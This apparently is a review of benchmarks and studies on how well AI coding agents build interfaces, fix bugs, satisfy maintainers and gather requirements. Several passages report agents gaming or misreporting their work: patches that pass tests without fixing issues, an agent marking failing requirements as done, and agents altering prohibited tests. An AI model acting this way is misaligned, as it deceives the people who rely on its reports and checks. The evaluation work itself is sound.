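Many projects use visual regression tests, which highlight differences between pictures of each component before and after a change. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) classified 189 issues that such tests had raised in open-source projects. About 40% concerned layout and 15% colour. The tests also caught unexpected side effects, such as a colour that changed because of an earlier pull request to seemingly unrelated files.

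Screenshot comparison detects a change but doesn't show whether the change is correct. A person has to decide whether each difference is deliberate, then either approve the new screenshot as the standard or ask for a fix. In one of the cases, the stored screenshot was the faulty one, with a column that was too wide. An agent allowed to approve its own screenshots could hide a mistake, much as it could by loosening a test.

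Browser interaction scripts open the program, click and type, and check what happens. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) uses them to grade repairs. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the chosen date, but typing an invalid date should leave the old one in place. A repair that removes the date in both cases fails. Scripts give repeatable results and can measure positions and colours, but they check only what their writers anticipated, so a page can pass every check and still look amateurish.

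An AI model can judge very different solutions to the same request by inspecting screenshots or operating the page itself, but it makes mistakes. GPT-5.5, the judge in JoyFrontBench, agreed with human reviewers on 83.5% of 726 pass-or-fail criteria. In WebCompass, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlation is a more lenient measure than agreement, because a judge that scores every page too generously can still put them in the right order. Opus 4.5 was also one of the models tested in WebCompass and came first overall, though the rankings it gave were mostly within one place of the human ones.

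Asking people for their preference, usually between two versions of a page, comes closest of these methods to measuring what users care about. It is slow and expensive, tastes differ, and people may favour an attractive page without noticing that part of it doesn't work. Short requests make the choice harder because, as Lei and colleagues point out, an inventive page may be what the user wanted or a misreading of the request. They therefore had a model expand each request into a detailed design document, which makes grading easier but the task less realistic.

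### JoyFrontBench: applications built from scratch

Qiao and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com interviewed more than 30 of its engineers and data analysts and turned their requirements into 100 problems, 70 of which form the test set. Each problem asks for a self-contained application, such as a finance dashboard or an animated drawing. The agent has up to five hours.

The problems break down into tasks, and the tasks into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Some criteria are mandatory because users can't reach their goal without them, and the tasks that contain these are core tasks. An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task meets two conditions:

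- It satisfies all of its mandatory criteria.
- It satisfies at least 80% of all its criteria.

Each model attempted every problem three times in the harness OpenHands:

| Model | Average task score | Applications that succeeded | Succeeded in all three runs | Mixed results | Failed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.6% | 57.6% | 38.6% | 37.1% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.0% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 65.7% | 14.3% |
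| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 37.1% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.8% | 47.6% | 21.4% | 51.4% | 27.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.6% | 40.0% | 14.3% | 51.4% | 34.3% |
| Average | 87.7% | 51.5% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 24.6% |

None of these models is among the strongest now available, so the best agents would probably do better. The harness also mattered more here than in most of the tests described earlier. GLM-5.3 came last in OpenHands but second in OpenCode, with a success rate of 49.0%. DeepSeek's success rate dropped to 35.7% in OpenCode.

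### How 88% of the tasks becomes half of the applications

One run of the finance dashboard, which is in the benchmark's public set, shows how the two scores can differ. Five of the application's seven tasks scored 100% and the other two scored 66.7%, for an average of (5 × 100 + 2 × 66.7) / 7 = 90.5%. But those two were core tasks, and each failed a mandatory criterion. When the user entered a transfer of −5, the page dropped the minus sign without warning and offered to send $5. After a valid transfer, the budget view did not update.

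An application also has several core tasks, and one failure is enough to sink it. The five models passed 80.2% of core tasks on average. If an application has three, and the chance of passing each is independent of the others, the chance of passing them all is

0.802³ = 51.6%

That almost exactly matches the measured 51.5%, but the match is partly luck, because the number of core tasks varies and failures probably cluster in the harder problems. With four core tasks, the same calculation would give 41%.

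The success rate depends somewhat on how strict the passing rule is. On the 30 public problems, the average was 58.2% when a core task had to meet 75% of its criteria, 50.9% at the standard 80%, and 44.9% at 90%. Some applications also failed over details that a user might forgive. An animated octopus playing the drums met all its mandatory criteria but failed because its arms did not taper and the drums did not move when struck. Runs like this, which met every mandatory criterion, made up 28.6% of the failed runs on the public set. If they counted as successes, the rate would rise from 50.9% to about 65%. The other failed runs missed at least one mandatory criterion, meaning a step that the user needed.

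The models' average success rate was 51.5%, but they consistently succeeded or failed on about half of the applications. Only 48.6% of applications had mixed results over three runs, compared with about 75% if each one had a 51.5% chance of success on every run. Kimi K3's results were the closest to a coin flip on each application. It had nearly the same success rate as GPT-5.6 Sol but built only half as many applications correctly in all three runs (its pass^3). Some of the inconsistency may come from the judge, which graded each run separately and could fail an application because of one wrong verdict.

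Visual quality was the weakest of eight areas for every model. It averaged 70.5%, compared with 95.3% for responding correctly to clicks, drags and typing. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at 83.1% and DeepSeek worst at 59.5%. These scores are not pass rates, because the judge grades presentation by comparing the page with a reference version and gives half marks to a page that looks equally good. The comparisons never affect whether an application succeeds, so one can succeed and still look worse than the reference.

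The benchmark uses Chinese-language requests from one company, and the applications have no servers or outside services behind them. It also doesn't test whether an agent can follow an existing project's conventions, since every run starts from scratch.

### Repairing defects in existing pages

WebCompass does test changes to existing pages. Its 1,526 tasks include 600 repairs, for which Lei and colleagues used an AI model to plant defects of the eleven types in working websites. The model under test received the website's code and a vague description of the problem, sometimes with a screenshot, and had to return a patch. The judge then scored three things:

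| Model | Patch targets the cause of the defect | Interactions work | Page matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.2 | 87.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.2 | 86.8 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.2 | 79.3 | 58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.4 | 80.6 | 61.3 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because nine of the eleven defect types don't affect the page's interactions, so a model earns most of that score by not breaking anything. The first column measures repair better, and its scores are much lower.

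In WebCompass, Lei and colleagues combine the items on a checklist with a harmonic mean, which a single bad item pulls down sharply, so the score isn't a success rate. If a patch scores 10, 10 and 0 out of 10 on three items, an ordinary average would be 67%. WebCompass raises the zero to 1 and calculates 3 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/0.1) = 25%. A model with a score of 54 may therefore have fixed well over half of the defects. Scores may also be lower because WebCompass judges patches against one reference solution, and there are often several reasonable ways to fix the same spacing or overflow problem.

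In WebCompass, Lei and colleagues call visual quality the most persistent bottleneck. Their results support this for edits to existing websites, where matching the intended style was the lowest of the three scores for all ten models. For new websites, style was the lowest score for only two models, and the others had more trouble implementing the requested behaviour. The models are now old, and they were asked for patches in a fixed format. A current agent that can open the page and try again has an easier job.

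### Fixing bugs from screenshots

Users often report visual bugs by attaching a picture. SWE-bench Multimodal applies the SWE-bench method to such reports. Its test set has 517 issues from JavaScript projects, including a drawing tool for business processes and a library for interactive maps. About 43% of the issues come with a screenshot of the interface, 26% with a picture of code and 12% with an animation.

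Early systems did badly. These results come from Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualRepair*, who compared their own system with those on the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2026:

| System | Model | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2% |
| SWE-agent Multimodal | GPT-4o | 12.2% |
| OpenHands-Versa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.4% |
| GUIRepair | o3 | 36.0% |
| VisualRepair | o3 | 37.9% |

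VisualRepair works in four steps:

1. It prepares the picture according to its type. For example, it picks out the key frames of an animation, crops blank areas from a screenshot, or extracts the text from a picture of code.
2. It finds the files and functions that probably contain the bug.
3. It asks the model to mark three suspicious regions of the picture, and makes a closer and a wider view of each. With the full picture, that gives ten views, and the model writes one patch for each.
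4. It discards patches that don't compile and, where it can reproduce the bug, those that leave the picture unchanged. The model then looks at the results of the remaining patches and takes the first that seems to fix the bug.

The same model solved 151 issues without the special handling of pictures or the zooming, 171 with only the picture handling, 166 with only the zooming, and 196 with both. Better visual evidence alone produced a useful gain, although writing ten patches also gives the model more chances to be right.

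Success rates varied widely between projects. VisualRepair solved 77 of the 79 issues from the map library OpenLayers, but only 28 of the 133 from Carbon, a library of interface components where following design rules is much of the work. Without OpenLayers, the overall success rate drops from 37.9% to 27.2%. These results come from o3, a model released in April 2025, so they are better evidence of the benefit of careful image handling than of what agents can do now.

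A screenshot can also be hard to read. In *Repository-Context-Guided Image Understanding for Agentic Software Development*, Yohena, Sota and colleagues (2026) planted 36 visual bugs, such as misspelled labels, swapped icons and wrong colours, in the editor for the children's programming language Scratch. They ran GPT-5.4 once on each bug in a simple harness and checked whether it changed the right file and no others. It did so for 33% of the bugs with a clear screenshot and for 22 to 28% with a blurred one. When the agent also received five clear pictures that they had generated from the project's own code, the rate on blurred screenshots rose to 36 to 42%. The largest gain was five more bugs out of 36, so it could be partly chance.

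The wording of the report mattered more than the picture did:

| What the report contains | Right file, no screenshot | Right file, clear screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the interface looks wrong | 3 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Also the kind of fault, such as a wrong label | 9 | 12 |
| Also the screen it is on | 9 | 14 |
| Also the name of the component | 26 | 23 |
| Also the exact fault, such as "Flie" for "File" | 36 | 35 |

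A screenshot helped the agent find the right file when the bug report was vague, but not when the report named the component. A few exact words in a report can therefore help an agent more than a sharper image. The study did not measure whether the agent then fixed the bug.

### What agents gain from seeing their own output

An agent doesn't have to rely on a picture from the user if it can run the program and look for itself. CUA-SWE measures how much this helps newer models. Its 105 tasks cover websites, games, mobile apps and the operation of online services. In one condition, the agent could read code and run commands. In the other, it could also view screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. Each model tried each task once:

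| Model | Web tasks, code only | Web tasks, with screen access | Games, code only | Games, with screen access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.8% | 66.7% | 17.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 58.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | 55.6% | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 30.6% | 55.6% | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.4% | 47.2% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

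These gains are large for most models, but they come mostly from information that an agent without screen access doesn't have. Some tasks put a requirement in a drawing or reference card that appears only in the running program. Where the request and the code already specified the behaviour, screen access made almost no difference on average, though the effect varied a lot between models. A correct patch also counts as a failure if the agent broke the rules on using its tools, which may partly explain why Sonnet 5 did worse with more access.

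Looking at the running program can still help an agent check its work. In one task, resizing an object in a drawing program didn't work properly. GPT-6 Astra fixed that, then dragged the object past the edge of its frame, saw that the object was no longer selected, and fixed that too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed the resizing, but their patches still had the second bug.

That kind of check depends on the agent recognising a fault when it appears. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave 15 agents applications with a real bug that shows up only after a sequence of user actions, without telling them what the bug was. The best agent found and fixed 59.0% of the bugs. Agents reached the affected feature in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. When given a detailed description of the bug, all five agents tested solved about 96% of the tasks.

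Agents similarly struggle with small visual differences. In *LiveWorkspace* (2026), GPT-5.2 had one round to make a web page match a target design. With structured records of the target and the current page, it repaired 11.8% of the differences, but the page's overall score fell from 91.2 to 90.0 because the repairs introduced new faults. When it also received an explicit list of the differences, it repaired 46.3% and the score rose to 91.9. With the list, it damaged about five other elements per page, compared with nearly 15 when its feedback came as screenshots. Newer models probably have better vision than GPT-5.2, but the list is easy to compute whenever a target design exists. Without a target design, someone has to look at the page and say what is wrong.

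## Would a project's maintainers accept the work?

Maintainers would probably reject about half of the agent patches that pass a benchmark's tests. This estimate comes from a March 2026 METR study in which maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed agents' patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not respond to reviews, so current agents working with feedback may do much better. People merge most of the pull requests that agents open on GitHub, but that rate depends heavily on which tasks people delegate and what they check before submitting.

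### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and models pass the tests about as often on those 95 as on the full set.

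The patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches and 47 human ones on GitHub without knowing which were which. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards a mergeable patch.

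The review differed from normal practice in two ways. CI could not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the agents, since maintainers usually expect a fix to come with a test.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had failed a good fix. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit found many more tests that reject valid solutions, so the assumption may slightly understate how many of the agents' patches maintainers would accept.

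### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

The 47 human patches were fixes the projects had merged, so a perfectly consistent reviewer would have accepted them all. The maintainers accepted 68%, but they didn't think the others were bad. On average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to a mergeable change, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Reviewers often want one more change, and different reviewers may want different changes.

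METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model's adjusted rate is the share of its patches that maintainers accept, divided by the share of merged human patches they accept. If they accept 34% of the model's patches and 68% of the human ones, its adjusted rate is 50%. Human patches always pass the hidden tests, so test scores need no adjustment.

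On average, acceptance was 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. The averages behind these gaps follow from the two figures:

| Average over the five models | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the hidden tests | 58% | 58% |
| Attempts that maintainers accept | 23% | 34% |
| Gap | 35 points | 24 points |

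Before the adjustment, maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev gives a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model. The adjusted rate is a little over 40%, which METR describes as "roughly half".

The human baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true human rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%, so the test scores overstate acceptance in either case.

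METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Adjusted scores were again about half the test scores, so rejections of nearly finished patches don't explain the gap. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

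### Why the maintainers refused patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that a meaningful share of refusals involved basic functional errors. In those cases the patch had passed the hidden tests without solving the problem.

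The reasons changed from model to model:

| Model | How the maintainers' verdicts differed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | They accepted many more patches than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | They accepted few more than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now only a matter of code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly better code quality than Opus 4 |
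| GPT-5 | Substantially worse code quality than the Anthropic models |

Code quality often affects later work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the C++ project jsonschema in which the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and send every warning in the program through it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest straight to the error output. For now, the user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. A test of the program's current output can't detect this flaw, which the benchmark treats as a reason to reject the patch.

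### Larger changes in the 2025 study

An earlier study by METR (2025) looked at larger changes. The human-written versions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these were their problems:

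| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 2 |
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring one of these four patches up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. A patch that a maintainer refuses can therefore still save time. The estimate is very rough because it covers so few patches and METR's staff made it by comparing them with the human versions. Both projects have unusually strict standards for documentation and testing, and the same code might be acceptable in a company's internal tool.

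### What a single attempt can't show

A human contributor can revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it, but METR's agents had only one attempt. The human patches were finished versions that had already been through review, so their 68% acceptance rate is probably higher than the rate for a person's first draft.

For these reasons, METR says it has not found a limit on what agents can do. It expects better prompting to fix many of the remaining problems, such as failing to follow a project's standards. An agent could probably fix some of the rejected work in a few minutes after a one-line comment. Other work might be harder to fix, since an agent that misunderstood the issue may also misunderstand the comment. The study's data don't distinguish between these cases.

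METR's study covers only three Python projects and one harness. Reviewers may have recognised fixes that their own projects had merged, which would have raised the acceptance rate for human-written fixes. The study still provides strong evidence for METR's narrower claim that a test score of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues.

The same data give very different 50% time horizons:

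| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data to get some of these numbers. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not about the exact factor.

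### Is the gap closing?

METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the finding suggestive, but the evidence may be weaker than that.

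Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same merge rates, inferring that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared three trends by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the trend to the others, and checking how well it predicted the missing model's merge rate. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and a steady rise (0.0129).

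Five models are too few to show that the trend is flat. Estimating a slope from four points adds error, so a flat line can predict better even when the true trend is upward. GPT-5, whose code quality was weak, also comes late in the data and pulls the trend down. Entropic Thoughts concedes that nobody had measured later models as carefully, and that they might be better.

The closest evidence on 2026 models is FrontierCode, although it isn't a replication because no maintainer reads the agents' patches. Instead, more than 20 maintainers wrote down in advance what they would insist on in their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines several methods:

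- Behaviour tests check the result. For complex tasks, an AI tool adapts the tests to the names the agent chose.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and lines changed catch patches that stray beyond the request.
- An AI judge checks whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Each task's author also looked for weaknesses in the grading by trying to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and a good one to fail.

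In June, Lu and colleagues reported a top score of 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, from Claude Opus 4.8. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the revised version 1.1. Epoch AI uses the same 100 tasks for its version 1.1 results, so the two figures are probably comparable, though some of the gain may come from the revision. A 20-point rise in under five months suggests that agents' code is getting closer to what maintainers want.

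FrontierCode may be stricter than real reviewers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases in the merged versions. Some code that maintainers accepted would presumably fail the benchmark, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% on that version could understate how often a real project would take its work. FrontierCode also relies partly on AI judges, as does the quality scoring in Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench.

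METR researcher Joel Becker wrote on X that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly, according to The Decoder. At that pace, Sonnet 4.5's sixfold gap between 8 and 50 minutes would take 8 to 16 months to close, and 15 months have passed since its release. Today's best agents may well produce work that maintainers would accept on tasks where the 2025 models only passed the tests. But their test scores have risen too, and a gap could remain on the longer tasks that people now give them.

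### Pull requests that agents open on GitHub

Real projects provide a different kind of evidence, because their maintainers decide whether to merge code they will have to live with. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests opened by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity):

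| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% |

Codex accounts for nearly two thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall rate drops to 50.9%. The ranking of agents also depends on the method. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a statistical model that allows for differences between repositories and between periods, and estimated Devin's rate as the lowest, at 43%.

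Merge rates also varied by type of change. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 79% of CI changes and 74% of build changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, which would reduce a 71% chance to about 68%.

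Humans' pull requests often fail as well. Ahmed, Waheed and Souati, in *Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?*, a student course report from the University of Waterloo, compared the same agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. They counted a pull request as failed if someone closed it without merging it or if it sat idle for more than 180 days:

| Type of change | Agents' failure rate | Humans' failure rate |
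|---|---|---|
| Tests | 18.2% | 30.6% |
| Documentation | 12.8% | 18.3% |
| Performance | 36.5% | 29.6% |
| Routine maintenance | 28.5% | 19.4% |
| Code style | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| All types | 22.8% | 19.7% |

The overall difference is only three points, but the human pull requests came from 818 projects and the agents' from 2,807, so the two groups did not always face the same reviewers. The data are also from 2025 or earlier, before the current models.

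### Why pull requests go unmerged

Ehsani and colleagues also sampled 600 rejected pull requests, spread across the five agents, and classified the 562 that were still accessible:

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without any meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Another pull request already covered the change | 142 | 25% |
| Failed builds or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
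| Feature that the maintainers didn't want | 24 | 4% |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or ignored instructions | 35 | 6% |

Only about a quarter of the rejections were mainly due to a fault in the code. In the largest group, nobody looked at the code, so those rejections are not evidence about its quality either way. Some pull requests were never meant to be merged, including one titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". Others were too large to read through, and one maintainer asked for "smaller granular PRs".

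Two people independently labelled the first 100 cases and agreed closely after refining their categories. Ahmed and colleagues then used two small AI models to label all 7,646 failures, but the models agreed on only 44.7% of them, so those labels deserve little weight. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours on 326 unmerged bug fixes and identified 12 different reasons they weren't merged.

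### Why a merge rate doesn't measure ability

An agent's merge rate depends partly on which tasks people give it. One given mostly documentation and small fixes will have a high merge rate even if it is useless for anything harder. Giving it difficult performance problems lowers the rate without making the agent any worse.

People can also check or correct an agent's work before opening a pull request. Suppose two agents each produce a good patch half the time, and maintainers merge only good patches. Users of the first agent submit everything. Users of the second read each patch first and throw away four in five of the bad ones:

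| | Good patches submitted | Bad patches submitted | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, 100 tasks | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Second agent, 100 tasks | 50 | 10 | 83% |

These invented numbers almost reproduce the real difference in merge rate between Codex (82.6%) and the other four agents together (50.9%). Filtering alone could therefore create a gap of that size between equally able agents, though this doesn't show that Codex users filtered its work this way. The merge rate also leaves out the time people spent reading and fixing patches before anyone else saw them.

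Some projects merge code with little or no review. In the full dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests, which includes many small projects, Ahmed and colleagues found a failure rate of only 8.2%, compared with 22.8% in the more popular projects. They attribute the difference to lighter scrutiny in the small projects. The person who approves a change there may be the one who asked the agent for it. Reputation also matters. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research in which the best single predictor of acceptance was whether the author belonged to the project's core team. An agent's patch may benefit from a core member's reputation, while the same patch from a stranger might wait for months.

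### After the merge

Merged code can still be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. The same agent wrote about 70% of those fixes, so people were spared much of the repair work.

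Poor structure can also make later changes harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading models on making a second change that built on either an agent's first change or a human's. Across four benchmarks, the models more often did worse when building on the agent's code, though the effect varied by model and type of task. The experiment stopped after two changes. Agents made all the second changes, so people might find agent code easier or harder to build on than the models did.

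More careful review might not catch these problems. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, merges that later needed a fix looked almost the same when merged as those that didn't. Within a project, the clearest warning sign was the number of commits (saved sets of edits) in the original pull request.

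## What happens when requirements are incomplete or other people are involved?

Agents complete very few large assignments when the requirements are scattered among colleagues, although finding the requirements is only part of the difficulty. In SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company, the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested change but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Other disturbances lowered scores less, by about 8 points when a user made conflicting edits to the code and about 11 points when agents had to switch between unfinished tasks. A better harness could probably recover some of these losses.

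### What the usual benchmark leaves out

Most coding benchmarks begin after someone has done part of an engineer's work. SWE-Bench Pro lists the requirements, and Zero2Repo supplies a specification for a whole project. Even with the short requests in Senior SWE-Bench, the agent works alone on code that nobody else is changing. An engineer in a company often has to ask someone what a request means, and adapt when the plan changes or a colleague edits the same file.

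In Real-SWE's billing task, an agent could in principle discover the tax rules by reading the code and testing the connected services. Reading would not reveal a rule that only an accountant knew.

### SWE-CoWork: 101 assignments in a simulated company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) contains 101 development assignments built from 101 real repositories in 11 programming languages. Each places the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know only part of what the agent needs. The agent starts with a brief handoff. It has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions between them, and make the change. Private tests then check the result.

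*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an AI-assisted article for the German site KIberblick, describes the setup in more detail. The handoff is a little over 200 words long, and six colleagues on average hold the requirements. The model GPT-5.6 Terra plays the colleagues. The agent has eight hours, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files on average, far more than a typical DeepSWE change. Some of the documents are also misleading. They include descriptions of solutions that the company rejected long ago, according to *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

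Cornelißen gives these results for the three best of the eleven models:

| Model | Tests for the new behaviour passed | Assignments fully completed (of 101) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |

No other model completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages in a typical run and learned under 2% of the requirements they held. Clearer instructions might change this behavior, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could have asked good questions.

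On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues sometimes put off answering, and in 153 of 450 such cases Opus never asked again, though Antipov reports that it still had hours left. A harness could probably fix this by keeping a list of unanswered questions and showing it to the model before it submits.

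### Why complete requirements didn't help more

Lei and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Each model's pass rate on tests for the new behaviour rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but neither completed more assignments than before.

With only 101 assignments, chance could hide a real change of several points. The result still suggests that asking questions isn't the main obstacle. An assignment counts as complete only if everything works, so one missed requirement is enough to fail it. In its final reports, Opus 5.5 marked 826 requirements as done, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. If those reports cover each assignment once, that is about eight requirements per assignment. If each has a 69% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are right is

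0.69⁸ = 5%

Opus actually completed 6.9%. Raising the chance for each requirement to 80% would give only 17%.

Cornelißen reports that, of the failed tests the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though Opus knew the requirement. In 49 runs, Opus stopped before completing the assignment. Antipov mentions a project that it declared finished while its notes still listed eight unresolved tasks. In 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, test code had changed or disappeared by the end.

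A checklist in the harness might catch the unfinished work. The false reports of success look more like a weakness in the agent's own checking, at least on changes this large, because it could run the program and had time to test it. Some failures may also come from faulty tests. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro turned out to be broken, and a 3,000-line change gives a test writer many more chances to require something nobody stated.

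The newest models may handle the organisational side better. *ORGWorld* (2026) simulates 56 companies, each for one nine-hour workday with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. These results show that a strong model can keep track of many obligations and colleagues over a simulated day. However, the benchmark tests office work rather than programming, so Fable 5.2 might still do poorly on SWE-CoWork.

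### A user who explains the problem gradually

Most people complain that something looks wrong, look at the result, and complain again, rather than writing a complete bug report at the start. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese technology company Tencent tested eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated user who behaves this way. The hidden tests run after every turn. If any fail, the user replies with another piece of information, and the agent tries again.

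The researchers modeled the user's communication style on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. The user may describe the symptom clearly or vaguely, and may offer a correct explanation, an irrelevant one, a wrong one or none. For example, if a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice, a helpful user reports the early dates and suggests the double conversion as the cause. An unhelpful user says that the export looks off and insists that the time zone is fine. The style changes from turn to turn, but every agent gets the same sequence of styles on a given task.

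This table shows the share of tasks that five of the agents had solved after a given number of turns:

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
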